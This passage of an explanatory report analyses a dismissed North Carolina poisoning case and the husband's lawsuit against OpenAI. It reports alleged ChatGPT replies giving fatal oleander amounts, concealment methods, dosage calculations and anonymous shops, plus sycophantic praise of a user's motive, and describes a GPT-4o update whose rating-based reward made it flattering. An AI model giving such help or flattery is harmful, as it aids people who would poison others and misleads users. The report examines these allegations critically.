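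The property charge concerned a broken window, which police described as her husband's. Fox News reported the charge as "injury to personal property". In law, personal property means movable possessions, not land or buildings, so the window may well have been a car window. No report gives the date of the damage or describes the evidence for it.

Neither allegation does much to support the felony charges. The alleged tracking began in September, six weeks after James Gates's second illness. A prosecutor could have offered it as a sign of hostility, but a parent in a custody fight might also want to know where the other parent goes, and the tracking would not show what was in a can in July.

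No published report explains how these two charges ended. An AI-assisted iHeartRadio article on the website of News Talk 550 KFYI reported in November 2026 that Cheryl Gates faced no pending criminal charges. If that is right, both had ended by then. No report mentions a conviction. Prosecutors may have dropped them along with the felonies, but they would have needed a different reason, because a stalking case doesn't depend on a laboratory test or a medical record.

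### What attempted murder requires

North Carolina's legislature has never defined attempt in a statute. Judges developed the definition case by case, so the Mecklenburg County District Court's warrant lists "common law" for the attempted murder count and a statute number for the other felony. In *State v. Melton*, the North Carolina Supreme Court (Hudson, 2018) restated the elements as an intent to commit the crime and an overt act that goes beyond mere preparation but falls short of the completed crime.

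Judges explain this to jurors with a model instruction, the UNC School of Government's *General Attempt Charge* (2011). Jurors must find beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant intended the crime and, with that intent, did something "calculated and designed" to bring it about. The act need not be the last one required, but "mere preparation or mere planning is not enough".

In this case the act would have been contaminating the drink. Prosecutors had difficulty proving that Cheryl Gates put a lethal drug in a can and left it for her husband. If they could have proved it, they would have had little trouble persuading a court that this went beyond preparation.

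Prosecutors also had to prove intent to kill, and the warrant made that harder. One count accuses her of trying to murder her husband, while the other gives the purpose of the contaminated drink as a "black out condition or incapacitation". Both counts have the same offence date, and the warrant describes only one drink. Wanting him to pass out does not necessarily mean wanting him to die. Prosecutors could have argued that the blackout was meant as a step towards killing him, or kept the contamination charge as an alternative for jurors who were unsure about attempted murder.

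Knowing the drug and the amount would have helped to settle the question, because a fatal dose in the can would have been strong evidence of intent to kill and a sedating dose would have fitted the lesser charge. James Gates recovered both times, which is consistent with a failed attempt to murder him, a successful attempt to incapacitate him, or an illness his wife did not cause.

The intent also has to exist when the defendant acts, so a search for lethal drugs in late September would not be direct evidence of what Cheryl Gates wanted in July.

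A conviction could have brought her a long prison sentence. Attempted first-degree murder is a Class B2 felony, on a scale that runs from A, the most serious, down to I. In *Melton*, the trial judge imposed 157 to 201 months for it, or roughly 13 to 17 years.

### Why planning may not be an attempt

*Melton* shows how much a person can do to plan a killing without committing attempted murder under North Carolina law. Darrell Melton was in a custody dispute with his former wife. In February 2015, he got into a car outside a Walmart with an undercover officer he believed was a hired killer. Melton gave the officer his former wife's name, address and photograph, told him when she would be alone, agreed that the killing would happen on a Thursday and handed over $10,000. Police arrested him as he returned to his own car.

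A jury convicted Melton of attempted first-degree murder and of solicitation, the crime of asking someone else to commit a crime. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the attempt conviction, reasoning that he had done everything he needed to do, but the state Supreme Court reversed it. Hudson called his conduct "ample and horrifying acts of solicitation" but found that neither Melton nor the supposed killer had begun to carry out the plan. Three justices dissented and would have left the question to the jury, according to the UNC School of Government's *Can Solicitation Become Attempt?* (2018).

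Hudson relied partly on a 1922 case about illegal liquor. The defendants had meal and bran and told the sheriff that they meant to make liquor, but they had no still. The court held that they had only been preparing. In a 1944 case, the court did find an attempt. Men who had agreed to buy stolen molasses were rolling the barrel out to their truck at night when officers intervened. In a 1984 appeal summarised by the UNC School of Government, a man with a gun in his jacket had watched a shop from the bushes and come near its entrance, but the court found too little evidence of attempted robbery.

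Police allege that Cheryl Gates made purchases for her plan and had medications and measuring equipment at home, which would have helped prosecutors distinguish her case from *Melton*. Melton depended on another person to do the killing, and the School of Government suggests that the result might have been different if he had also supplied a weapon or poison. But by the reasoning applied to the man in the bushes, who had a gun and a target in view, research, a written list and a supply of drugs would probably still count as preparation until she moved to put something in a drink.

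Other states might have treated the same evidence differently. Georgia and Ohio follow the Model Penal Code, a model criminal law drafted by legal scholars, under which a "substantial step" toward a crime is enough for an attempt if it strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose. Hudson explained that this approach considers what the defendant has already done, while North Carolina's considers what remains to be done. In Ohio, a list of drugs marked "lethal", followed by purchases of those drugs, might have been enough for a jury. That is an inference, and it assumes prosecutors could prove who wrote the list and what she bought.

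### What the contamination charge requires

The contamination charge looks easier to prove because it requires no intent to kill. But section 14-401.16 of the North Carolina General Statutes, *Contaminate food or drink to render one mentally incapacitated or physically helpless*, still requires that a person knowingly contaminate food or drink with a controlled substance that would leave someone incapacitated or helpless, and intend that effect. The offence is a Class H felony, one step above the lowest class.

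The crime is complete once the person contaminates the drink, even if nobody swallows it. Prosecutors could in theory have proved it without showing that James Gates fell ill, but they would have had to identify the drug.

The warrant's phrase "prescription medications" would not on its own satisfy the statute, which requires a controlled substance, because many prescription medicines are not controlled. The phrase could still describe a crime, because the North Carolina General Assembly's 1997 act creating the offence lists several prescription sedatives as controlled drugs. The count's title ends in "W/CS", evidently short for "with controlled substance", but the sentence accusing Cheryl Gates leaves that term out. Prosecutors could probably have corrected the wording when they took the case to a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether a felony case should go to trial, but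 they would still have needed to know what the drug was.

The same statute also appears to make it a crime to possess a controlled substance in order to contaminate someone's drink. The wording is clumsy and lawyers could argue about its scope, but a charge under that subsection might not have required a contaminated drink. Police could have checked the medications they seized against the state's list of controlled drugs and used the note and the ChatGPT research as evidence of purpose. The published documents do not show whether any of the medications was controlled or whether prosecutors considered this charge.

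Police could also have used a broader law. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Distribution of certain food or beverage prohibited* covers anyone who knowingly puts food or drink containing a harmful or poisonous substance where a person might consume it. The substance doesn't have to be a controlled drug, and the offence rises to a Class C felony if a poison in the drink might cause death or serious injury. A charge under this law would have avoided the problem with "prescription medications", but prosecutors would still have had to prove that the drink contained something harmful.

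A case in Wilmington, North Carolina, shows how much a prosecution can depend on laboratory tests. In August 2025, police there charged James Yokeley, then chair of a county elections board, with contaminating two girls' ice cream with a controlled substance. Police had the pills, which the girls had not swallowed, and a preliminary field test had identified the pills as illegal drugs. Police also said that surveillance video showed Yokeley putting the pills in the ice cream, according to ABC11's *Some charges dismissed against NC man* (2026).

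Prosecutors nevertheless dropped both contamination counts and a drug possession charge that December. WWAY's *Several charges dismissed against man accused of drugging ice cream* cited the dismissal notice in reporting that the laboratory had found the pills were not a controlled substance under state law. The notice did not cover a separate charge of felony child abuse.

Prosecutors in Charlotte had less evidence. No published report mentions a video of anyone contaminating James Gates's drink or a laboratory test of the drink. The affidavit's reference to a "foreign controlled substance" is no stronger as evidence than the field test in Wilmington, which proved wrong. Even if James Gates had kept the can and a laboratory had found a drug in it, the contamination charge could have failed because the drug was not on the state's list. The attempted murder charge would not have failed for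 that reason, since a person can try to kill with any poison.

### The evidence for each element

The table compares what prosecutors had to prove with the published evidence. "Documented" means only that police or James Gates's lawyers have described a record or an object. The public has not seen most of these items.

| What the state had to prove | Documented | Resting on James Gates's word | Missing from the public record |
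|---|---|---|---|
| Cheryl Gates intended to kill (attempted murder) | Alleged research into lethal drugs; a note marking some amounts "lethal" | His discovery of the note | Proof of who wrote the note and when; a message stating that aim |
| She put a drug in his drink (both felonies) | Unidentified purchases; seized medications and equipment | Odd-tasting drinks and sudden illness | A tested drink; a witness, recording or admission |
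| The drug was a controlled substance (contamination) | The affidavit's phrase "foreign controlled substance" | Possibly the evidence he gave police | The drug's name; a laboratory result |
| The drug would incapacitate a person (contamination) | Nothing specific | His description of weakness and confusion | The drug and the amount; a medical examination |
| She intended to incapacitate him (contamination) | Alleged research into incapacitating drugs | Nothing specific | The dates of the relevant searches |

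Both felony charges depend on the second row. The purchases, medications and equipment would all exist even if Cheryl Gates had only planned to poison her husband, so they cannot show that she went ahead.

James Gates's testimony could supply only part of the missing evidence. He can describe how the drinks tasted and how he felt afterwards, but he is not reported to have seen his wife touch them. Even jurors who believed him completely would have had to infer that a drug caused his illness and that she added it. The research and the note would have made both inferences more reasonable, particularly if she had asked about incapacitating drugs just before 12 July.

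That might have been enough to get the case to a jury. As Hudson explained, a North Carolina judge asked to dismiss a charge for lack of evidence must give the state the benefit of every reasonable inference. Convincing twelve jurors beyond a reasonable doubt would have been much harder.

### The dismissal in April 2026

Prosecutors dropped the two felony charges in April 2026, about six months after the arrest. Citing state court filings in Charlotte, the Daily Pioneer reported that prosecutors gave insufficient evidence as the reason.

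The iHeartRadio article on KFYI's website gives more specific reasons: prosecutors could not prove an "overt act", and a key reason for the dismissal was the lack of preserved physical evidence and medical documentation. The source of these details is unclear because the paragraph on the dismissal has no link, though the article links elsewhere to reports by NBC News, USA Today and Bloomberg. It also attributes the comments about missing evidence to "investigators", although the decision was up to prosecutors. The quotation marks around "overt act" suggest that the phrase came from a court filing or from someone involved in the case.

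The general reason, insufficient evidence, is therefore better supported than the specific ones. The specific reasons are probably right too, because they match NTD's October 2025 report of a lack of treatment, and no test result has been published. They would also explain why the evidence was insufficient. The overt act was contaminating the drink, and the most obvious way to prove it was with a preserved can or a blood test. Without either, prosecutors had a good deal of evidence of preparation but little evidence of an attempt.

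The arrest may have been justified even though the charges were later dismissed. A magistrate needed only probable cause in October, and detectives may have expected to find more evidence in the seized devices or equipment. James Gates repeated his accusation in a lawsuit seven months later, so it is unlikely that prosecutors dropped the charges because their main witness had withdrawn.

When Mecklenburg County prosecutors dismissed another case, over a fatal shooting, they wrote that the state did not have "a reasonable likelihood of success at trial" in disproving self-defence, WSOC-TV reported. Prosecutors can reach that conclusion and still believe that the defendant committed the crime. It is not known whether they believed that about Cheryl Gates. The district attorney's office declined to comment when her husband sued OpenAI, and her lawyer did not immediately respond to a request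 for comment.

### Whether the charges could return

Prosecutors can probably refile the charges. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Voluntary dismissal of criminal charges by the State* lets a prosecutor drop charges in open court before or during a trial, or in writing at any time. The statute doesn't require a judge's approval or a finding about the evidence. A prosecutor could file the same notice whether the defendant had committed the crime and left no proof, had planned it and stopped, or was innocent.

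The clerk must also record whether the court had chosen a jury or heard evidence. This matters because the constitutional ban on trying a person twice for the same crime generally takes effect once a jury is sworn in or, in a trial without a jury, once the judge begins to hear evidence. Cheryl Gates's case ended before a trial, so the ban should not prevent a new prosecution.

Prosecutors who dismiss a case "with prejudice" give up the right to refile it. The same district attorney's office agreed to do this in November 2026 for a felony charge over a rental car, after an agreement with the dealer, according to *Womack Rental Car Charge Dropped by Mecklenburg DA* (Beckett, 2026). No published report describes the Gates dismissal as "with prejudice", and prosecutors who lacked evidence would have had little reason to give up the option of refiling if some emerged later.

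Deadlines are also unlikely to stop prosecutors from bringing the charges again. Under the statutory text in FindLaw's *Voluntary dismissal*, a dismissal does not pause any deadline for bringing charges, which suggests that prosecutors can refile after one. North Carolina has no such deadline for felonies. Most misdemeanours have a two-year limit, so if prosecutors dropped the stalking charge, they would generally have until September 2027 to revive it.

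Prosecutors would need new evidence to bring new charges, and a blood or urine test is no longer possible. Traces of a drug on the seized equipment could help if police still have it, as could a message in which Cheryl Gates admitted contaminating a drink. The full chat log could show what she asked in the days before each illness. James Gates's lawyers can seek that log from OpenAI in the civil case, and prosecutors could then obtain it. Cheryl Gates has a strong reason to refuse to testify in her husband's lawsuit, whether or not she did what he alleges, because prosecutors could use her answers against her if they brought new charges.

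## The chat screenshots filed with the lawsuit

James Gates's complaint includes screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that he attributes to his wife. They could help prove why she wanted information about poisons and how ChatGPT responded, but they are much weaker evidence that she put anything in his drink. Coverage of the screenshots mentions no message in which she said she had done so.

### The conversations in order

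According to the complaint, Cheryl Gates's use of ChatGPT changed gradually. News reports give the order of the conversations but not their dates. Most reports date her alleged research into drugs and poisons to between July and September 2025, though We Got This Covered puts its start in late 2024. Her ordinary conversations may have started earlier.

According to the Daily Pioneer, she first used ChatGPT for routine questions about work and the household. Questions about an occupational therapist's daily work could help her husband's lawyers show that the account was hers.

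She then began to write about her marriage. The AI-assisted iHeartRadio article on the website of News Talk 550 KFYI reports that she confided her growing frustration to ChatGPT. Lawyers for her husband, James Gates, allege that she came to believe he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing. The legal news report *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, from Law360, adds that she allegedly believed he was abusive. None of these accounts quotes a message or a reply from this period. ChatGPT might have told her that her husband really was spying on her, or it might have sympathised and suggested a divorce lawyer. His lawyers could describe either response as validation, but the first would be much worse for OpenAI.

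Later, she allegedly asked whether oleander was poisonous and said that her husband might feed it to her without her noticing. The screenshots reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much oleander could be fatal and how someone might hide it. She also asked whether it would show up in an autopsy report. "This is a critical question," ChatGPT replied, adding that she was "asking it for exactly the right reason".

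That reply makes sense only if she had given a reason. She had probably written that she was afraid of being poisoned, earlier in that conversation or in a previous one. ChatGPT could not check whether this was true, yet it praised her motive. The Daily Pioneer does not print the rest of the reply, which might have answered the question directly or urged her to call the police.

None of the three accounts mentions a refusal, a warning or a referral to a doctor, the police or a domestic violence service. According to KFYI, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated her fears when it should have discouraged harmful behaviour. But lawyers suing OpenAI have little reason to attach screenshots of ChatGPT giving good advice, so the lack of a reported warning is only weak evidence that ChatGPT gave none.

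### Quoted words, summaries and interpretations

Some claims about the chats describe text visible in a screenshot. Others are the lawyers' summaries of conversations they may not have attached. Still others are the lawyers' arguments about what ChatGPT's answers amounted to or how they affected Cheryl Gates. The table sorts the main claims using news reports, so reading the complaint itself could show that some belong in a different row.

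| Type of claim | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Words quoted from a reply | Praise for the autopsy question | Daily Pioneer, which does not say outright that the quotation comes from a screenshot |
| A reporter's description of screenshots | A fatal amount of oleander; ways to hide it | Daily Pioneer |
| The complaint's summary | Routine questions; fears about her husband; the self-protection explanation | Daily Pioneer |
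| The complaint's summary | Dosage calculations; advice on concealing the alleged poisoning; local shops | KFYI |
| The complaint's interpretation | "Echo chamber and amplifier"; "delusions" | Daily Pioneer |
| The complaint's interpretation | A "personalized plan" for murder | Law360 |

The table lists claims about dosages and concealment in two places because the screenshots reportedly contain general information about oleander, while the complaint alleges that ChatGPT calculated dosages for the poisoning itself and suggested how to conceal it. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT named Charlotte shops where she could buy dangerous substances anonymously, but no news report describes a screenshot of that answer.

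The oleander exchanges don't match the rest of the evidence well. Police accused Cheryl Gates of putting prescription medications in an energy drink, and the handwritten note reportedly listed prescription drugs. A screenshot of ChatGPT calculating amounts of the drugs on the note would be far more important, because it would connect the account, the note and the alleged method. The lawyers may have filed one. If they have only the oleander exchanges, the screenshots are better evidence that she was interested in poison than of what happened in July and August.

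The phrase "echo chamber and amplifier" combines two allegations. An echo chamber repeats what a person already believes, and a few agreeable replies could be enough to support that claim. To prove amplification, which means making a belief stronger, James Gates's lawyers would need early conversations in which his wife's suspicions were milder, then replies that encouraged them, and later messages in which they had grown. Even then, her suspicions could have grown because the marriage was getting worse.

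The word "delusions" also comes from the lawyers, who represent the man she was suspicious of. No published report mentions a psychiatric diagnosis. Each spouse accused the other of domestic violence in the custody case, so whether she had any reason to fear him is disputed.

By "personalized plan", the lawyers could mean a plan that ChatGPT wrote in response to a single request. They could also mean answers to separate questions that Cheryl Gates asked over several weeks, which the lawyers then combined. In that case, OpenAI could argue that no single conversation revealed what she was doing.

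Other plaintiffs have described GPT-4o in similar terms. An anonymous woman's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the same San Francisco court in April, alleges that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no" and that it validated users' delusions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Like James Gates, she blames OpenAI for what ChatGPT told someone else. The similarity could mean that the model had a consistent fault, or that lawyers are reusing a description that has worked in other complaints, but in either case it doesn't show what ChatGPT told Cheryl Gates.

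### Fear or pretext?

Cheryl Gates may have asked about oleander because she feared that her husband would poison her, or she may have invented that fear to get answers that ChatGPT would otherwise have refused. The few reported exchanges fit both explanations, and her lawyers have not publicly offered either.

The question whether oleander is poisonous reveals almost nothing, since gardeners and pet owners ask it too. The autopsy question is more suspicious, because people who think they are being poisoned usually want to know how to recognise the symptoms and get treatment. But a frightened person might still wonder whether her husband would get away with poisoning her, especially if she was thinking of telling someone about her fears.

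The rest of the chat log could help show whether her fear was sincere or a pretext. Questions about symptoms, antidotes or having her own food tested would suggest sincere fear, as would messages from the same weeks in which she told a friend, a doctor or a lawyer that she was afraid. Pretext would be more likely if she asked about her husband's weight, his medicines or what he drank, because the answers would not help her protect herself. It would also be more likely if ChatGPT refused a question and she then asked it again, adding the self-protection explanation.

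If the alleged answer about shops exists and she asked for it, it would be the best evidence of pretext so far. Someone afraid of being poisoned has no obvious need to buy poison anonymously. She might have asked to find out how easily her husband could get it, but that is a less natural reason.

Her alleged purchases could be even more useful if police identified them. A security camera or a lockable food box would suggest fear, but one of the substances she had asked about would suggest she planned to use it. The note reportedly contains the phrase "dosage plans," which fits pretext better than fear.

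A person can also sincerely believe that a relative is dangerous and decide to attack first. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025. His mother's estate alleges in a lawsuit over the deaths that ChatGPT had affirmed his beliefs that she was monitoring him and had tried to poison him (Fortune, 2025). So if Cheryl Gates's fear was real, it would explain why she asked about poison, but it would not prove that she meant no harm.

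James Gates's complaint seems to depend on some of Cheryl Gates's fear being sincere, because ChatGPT could not have amplified her delusions about him if she had made them up. His lawyers could argue that she believed he was spying on her and lied only when she said he might poison her, or that her fear was sincere at first and became a pretext later. Either argument would require dates and much more of the conversation.

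### Who typed the messages and how James Gates got them

A screenshot of a ChatGPT conversation doesn't show who typed the questions, but personal details in it can help identify the person. If one conversation moved from a problem at Gates's school to an argument with her husband and then to oleander, it would be hard to believe a stranger typed it. But her husband would have known many of the same details, so OpenAI's lawyers might look for login records or messages sent while he was somewhere else.

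OpenAI's statement makes it unlikely that someone invented the conversations altogether. The company acknowledged banning the user and did not publicly dispute that the replies were genuine, but it has not confirmed any particular screenshot.

None of the news accounts explains how James Gates obtained the screenshots. He might have found the conversations open on a shared computer, received copies from the police or requested them in the custody case. Users can also download their chat history, so a court might have required his wife to produce hers.

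The answer could affect how jurors see both spouses. If he had read her private conversations before he found the note, her belief that he was spying on her would have had some basis, and the word "delusions" would be harder to defend. No report suggests that he did, and this is only an inference. If the screenshots came from the police, OpenAI would have less reason to suspect that he had altered or selected them, although his lawyers would still have chosen which ones to file.

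Screenshots also leave out information needed to judge the replies. In 2025 ChatGPT did not normally display a time beside each message, which is a serious gap in a case that depends so much on dates. A user could also edit a question and resend it, and the display then showed the newer version unless someone switched back. Even an uncropped screenshot could therefore omit a refusal.

ChatGPT could also draw on stored details from earlier conversations, and users could save instructions about how they wanted it to respond. If Cheryl Gates had written weeks earlier that she was afraid of her husband, ChatGPT might have relied on that message when it praised her "right reason", and the screenshot would not necessarily show the earlier message.

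### How a court would authenticate the screenshots

James Gates could attach the screenshots to his complaint without proving they were genuine. His lawyers will have to authenticate them before showing them to a jury, by offering evidence that they are what he claims. Under California's Evidence Code, the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that they are. The jurors may still decide that a screenshot is incomplete, altered or made by someone else.

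The person who took the screenshots could testify about the device, the account and the date. The lawyers could also point to details in the messages that few people other than Cheryl Gates would have known. California law presumes that a printout accurately reproduces the information on a computer, unless the other side offers evidence that it does not. That presumption would not help prove who typed the message, and it would not settle whether someone had changed the text on the screen before taking the picture.

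OpenAI's own records would be the best check on the screenshot. If the company still has the conversation, its copy should include the time of each message and the model that generated each reply. If the two matched, OpenAI would find it very difficult to dispute the screenshot, and James Gates would not need to rely on his wife, who has good reason not to testify.

Cheryl Gates's messages could also raise a hearsay problem, because they reportedly accuse James Gates of being capable of poisoning her. Courts generally restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. His lawyers could say they are offering the messages for another purpose, to show what she told ChatGPT before it answered. OpenAI might use them the same way, to show that she had described herself as a potential victim. The messages would not be good evidence that he planned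 to harm her.

California's Evidence Code also limits what either side can gain from selective quoting. When one side puts part of a conversation in evidence, the other can introduce the rest of it on the same subject. If ChatGPT told Cheryl Gates to call the police just after the quoted praise, OpenAI's lawyers could show that to the jury.

### Why the full chat log matters

OpenAI has already used a longer chat history to answer a complaint built on excerpts. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their lawsuit, which is before the same San Francisco court, alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and encouraged him over several months. The *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn.

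OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited messages in which he described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used ChatGPT.

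The parents' excerpts and OpenAI's figure could both be accurate, because ChatGPT may have recommended help many times and still given dangerous answers in between. The total doesn't show when each referral appeared or whether ChatGPT then answered the question anyway. Both OpenAI and the parents' lawyers chose which parts of the history to emphasise, so a jury would need the full conversations to judge either account.

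A full log could change the Gates case in similar ways. It might contain warnings, refusals or referrals to a domestic violence service that James Gates's lawyers left out. It might show that his wife already believed he was spying on her when she first mentioned him, which would weaken the claim that ChatGPT fed that belief. The log could also be worse for OpenAI than the screenshots. If it showed that she stopped mentioning self-protection and wrote openly about harming her husband, OpenAI could no longer say that ChatGPT was answering a frightened woman.

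Getting the log may be difficult. WTOP (2025) reports that the public chats in the Soelberg case contain no specific conversation about killing his mother and that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give her estate the full history. In the Gates case, the account belonged to a living woman who is not suing anyone. She may object to her husband's lawyers reading all of her conversations, and OpenAI may argue that privacy law bars it from handing them over without her consent. A judge could protect her privacy by limiting disclosure to certain dates or subjects, but that might leave out the early conversations that the "amplifier" allegation depends on.

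Some conversations may no longer exist if she deleted them after the copyright order lapsed. NTD reports that police say she also used other online tools, so even a complete ChatGPT log might not cover all of her research.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, though they do not always follow it. Under the rules in place in 2025, models were not supposed to give detailed, practical steps for harming people. When a request was ambiguous, they were supposed to assume good intentions without needlessly helping anyone cause harm. They were also supposed to avoid sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

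These rules clearly allowed ChatGPT to tell Cheryl Gates that oleander is poisonous, since withholding that fact could put someone in danger. Information about fatal amounts and ways to hide the plant is harder to judge, because it might be of some use to a person afraid of being poisoned but would also be useful to a poisoner. ChatGPT could have helped the frightened person without helping a poisoner much by concentrating on symptoms, emergency treatment and the police. How far the answer broke the rules depends on how detailed it was.

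The alleged dosage calculations and shop recommendations would be much harder to defend. If ChatGPT calculated how much of a drug to give a particular man, or recommended where to buy a poison anonymously, its answer would look like practical help with harming someone. OpenAI would then have to explain why a claim of self-protection was enough for ChatGPT to provide it.

When ChatGPT praised the autopsy question, it broke the rule against sycophancy more clearly than the rule against dangerous information. It could have answered or declined to answer without telling her that her reason was the right one.

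In another case, the widow of a Florida mass shooting victim sued OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT had allegedly given the gunman. A company spokesperson said ChatGPT had provided "factual responses" containing widely available information and had not encouraged harmful activity, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI could say the same about ChatGPT's answers on whether oleander is poisonous. The argument works less well for the praise, because no public source could have told ChatGPT why Cheryl Gates was asking. The plaintiffs in the Florida case make a broader version of this point by describing ChatGPT as an active product that shapes its conversations, The Decoder reports.

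### GPT-4o and the sycophantic update

OpenAI admitted in the spring of 2025 that one version of GPT-4o had been too agreeable. It had released an update in late April and reversed it about a week later, according to a profile on the website of Edelson, the law firm representing Adam Raine's parents. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. It had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. The new reward had weakened other training signals that limited flattery. Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other test results looked good.

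The admission is of limited help to James Gates because OpenAI withdrew the update more than two months before 8 July, when most reports say the alleged research began. If that date is right, his wife was not using that version when she asked about poisons. She might have been using it in April if she was already writing about her marriage by then, or if her research had begun in late 2024, as We Got This Covered reports. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI knew GPT-4o could become sycophantic and had a reason to watch for the problem afterwards.

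Complaints about the model extended beyond that week. Olson (2025) writes in *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* that ChatGPT's flattery was so well known in 2025 that people called it "glazing". The column also describes Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man whose lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT praised his theory of faster-than-light travel and helped push him into a psychotic episode. The reply to Cheryl Gates's autopsy question has the same flattering tone, but one sentence cannot establish how the model usually behaved, and writing style is an unreliable way to identify which model wrote the reply.

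The date of the oleander exchanges could also help identify which model produced them. The lawsuit reportedly blames GPT-4o, but OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model on 7 August 2025. After users complained, the company brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying subscribers. In July, before James Gates's first reported illness, his wife would probably have been using GPT-4o. By the second, on 18 August, she would have been using GPT-5 unless she paid for ChatGPT and had chosen the older model. If the oleander exchanges came from September and she had a free account, the complaint may be blaming the wrong model for them.

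### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI revised its rules in October 2025, a month after the alleged research ended, adding guidance on users who show signs of delusions. Under this guidance, models should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful beliefs. A similar rule would have been relevant to Cheryl Gates's alleged fears about her husband if those fears were delusions.

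OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations to safer models and introduced parental controls, according to The American Bazaar. In its response to James Gates's lawsuit, it cited expanded crisis resources and stronger safety features. These changes might have helped if ChatGPT had recognised her messages as signs of distress. They would have done less to stop a calm user with a plausible story about protecting herself, because the system might not have detected any distress.

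OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so lawyers can no longer test the model by typing Cheryl Gates's questions into the public version. OpenAI may be able to run a stored copy for the court, but repeating the autopsy question might produce a different answer, particularly without the earlier conversations that ChatGPT could draw on at the time.

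## What the lawsuit against OpenAI has to prove

James Gates's lawyers have to prove that someone poisoned him, that his wife, Cheryl, did it, that ChatGPT's replies contributed materially, that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, and that a safer design would have prevented it. To convict her, prosecutors in Charlotte would have had to prove what she did and what she intended. His lawyers need only a preponderance of the evidence on each point, but without medical records or laboratory tests, the poisoning itself is still the hardest to prove.

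### The defendants and the nine claims

James Gates is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on nine causes of action (separate legal grounds for holding a defendant liable), according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). He wants unspecified damages for physical, emotional and financial harm, V101.1 reports. Neither the Daily Pioneer nor V101.1 lists the causes of action or names his lawyers.

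Other lawsuits suggest what the nine claims might be. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in the same court, makes seven: strict liability for a design defect, strict liability for failure to warn, negligence versions of both, negligence under California's business code, violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and negligent undertaking. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a student who died by suicide, brought nine, including wrongful death and survival claims, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). James Gates is alive and cannot bring either of those, so his nine must differ.

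In a design defect claim, the plaintiff would argue that ChatGPT is a dangerous product, like a car with bad brakes. Liability is strict, so he would not have to prove OpenAI was careless. California has allowed injured bystanders to bring such claims since 1969, so it should not matter that his wife was the one using ChatGPT. His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI puts engagement before safety, according to Law360, so the alleged defect is probably GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users and keep them talking.

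California's Supreme Court made design-defect claims easier to prove in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That burden could shift to OpenAI only after James Gates proved that ChatGPT's design had injured him.

Failure to warn fits the case less well. A notice that ChatGPT can reinforce false beliefs might have helped a user with sincere fears, but it would not have stopped someone planning a poisoning. The plaintiff's lawyers could argue instead that OpenAI should have warned him or the police. Californians generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect anyone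 a patient seriously threatens. A court would have to extend that rule a long way to cover a chatbot company.

To prove negligence, the plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, for example by releasing GPT-4o after too little testing. Negligent undertaking is a narrower version of this claim, under which a company that takes on a protective task, such as monitoring accounts for threats, can be liable for doing it badly.

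The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" the attempt on his life, V101.1 reports. That sounds like a claim of civil aiding and abetting, although it may not be one of the nine. In California, such a claim requires that the person accused of aiding a wrong knew about it and gave substantial help. ChatGPT processed Cheryl Gates's messages, but no published report says that any OpenAI employee read them at the time. A judge would have to decide whether a company knows what its software has processed.

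A chief executive is not liable for a company's wrongs merely because he runs it. To win his claim against Altman, James Gates would have to show that Altman personally took part in a decision that made ChatGPT dangerous. Adam Raine's parents have made this kind of allegation, accusing Altman of rushing the release of GPT-4o in 2024.

The choice of state law could matter as much as any piece of evidence. OpenAI might argue that North Carolina law applies because both spouses lived there and the alleged poisoning happened there. That could remove the strict liability claims, since North Carolina does not allow strict liability in product cases. The state also usually bars a plaintiff from recovering anything if his own carelessness contributed to his injury, so OpenAI could use James Gates's reported remark that his drinks had tasted odd for months. Under California law, carelessness would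 only reduce his damages. This is an inference about what OpenAI might do.

### Proving the poisoning and who did it

The voluntary dismissal in North Carolina does not bar the lawsuit, because no jury decided whether Cheryl Gates poisoned her husband. Even an acquittal would not have barred it. In 1997, a civil jury held O. J. Simpson liable for two deaths after a criminal jury had acquitted him. A judge might not let OpenAI tell jurors about the dismissal, since a prosecutor's opinion of the evidence does not show what happened.

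The evidence that someone poisoned James Gates consists mainly of his own account of two sudden illnesses, at least one of them after drinks at home. The evidence of planning could make that account more believable. If jurors accept that his wife was researching incapacitating drugs just before 12 July, his sudden illness that day looks less like a coincidence. They could reasonably decide that poison was the most likely explanation without ruling out all the others. That argument mostly fails if the searches and the handwritten note date from September.

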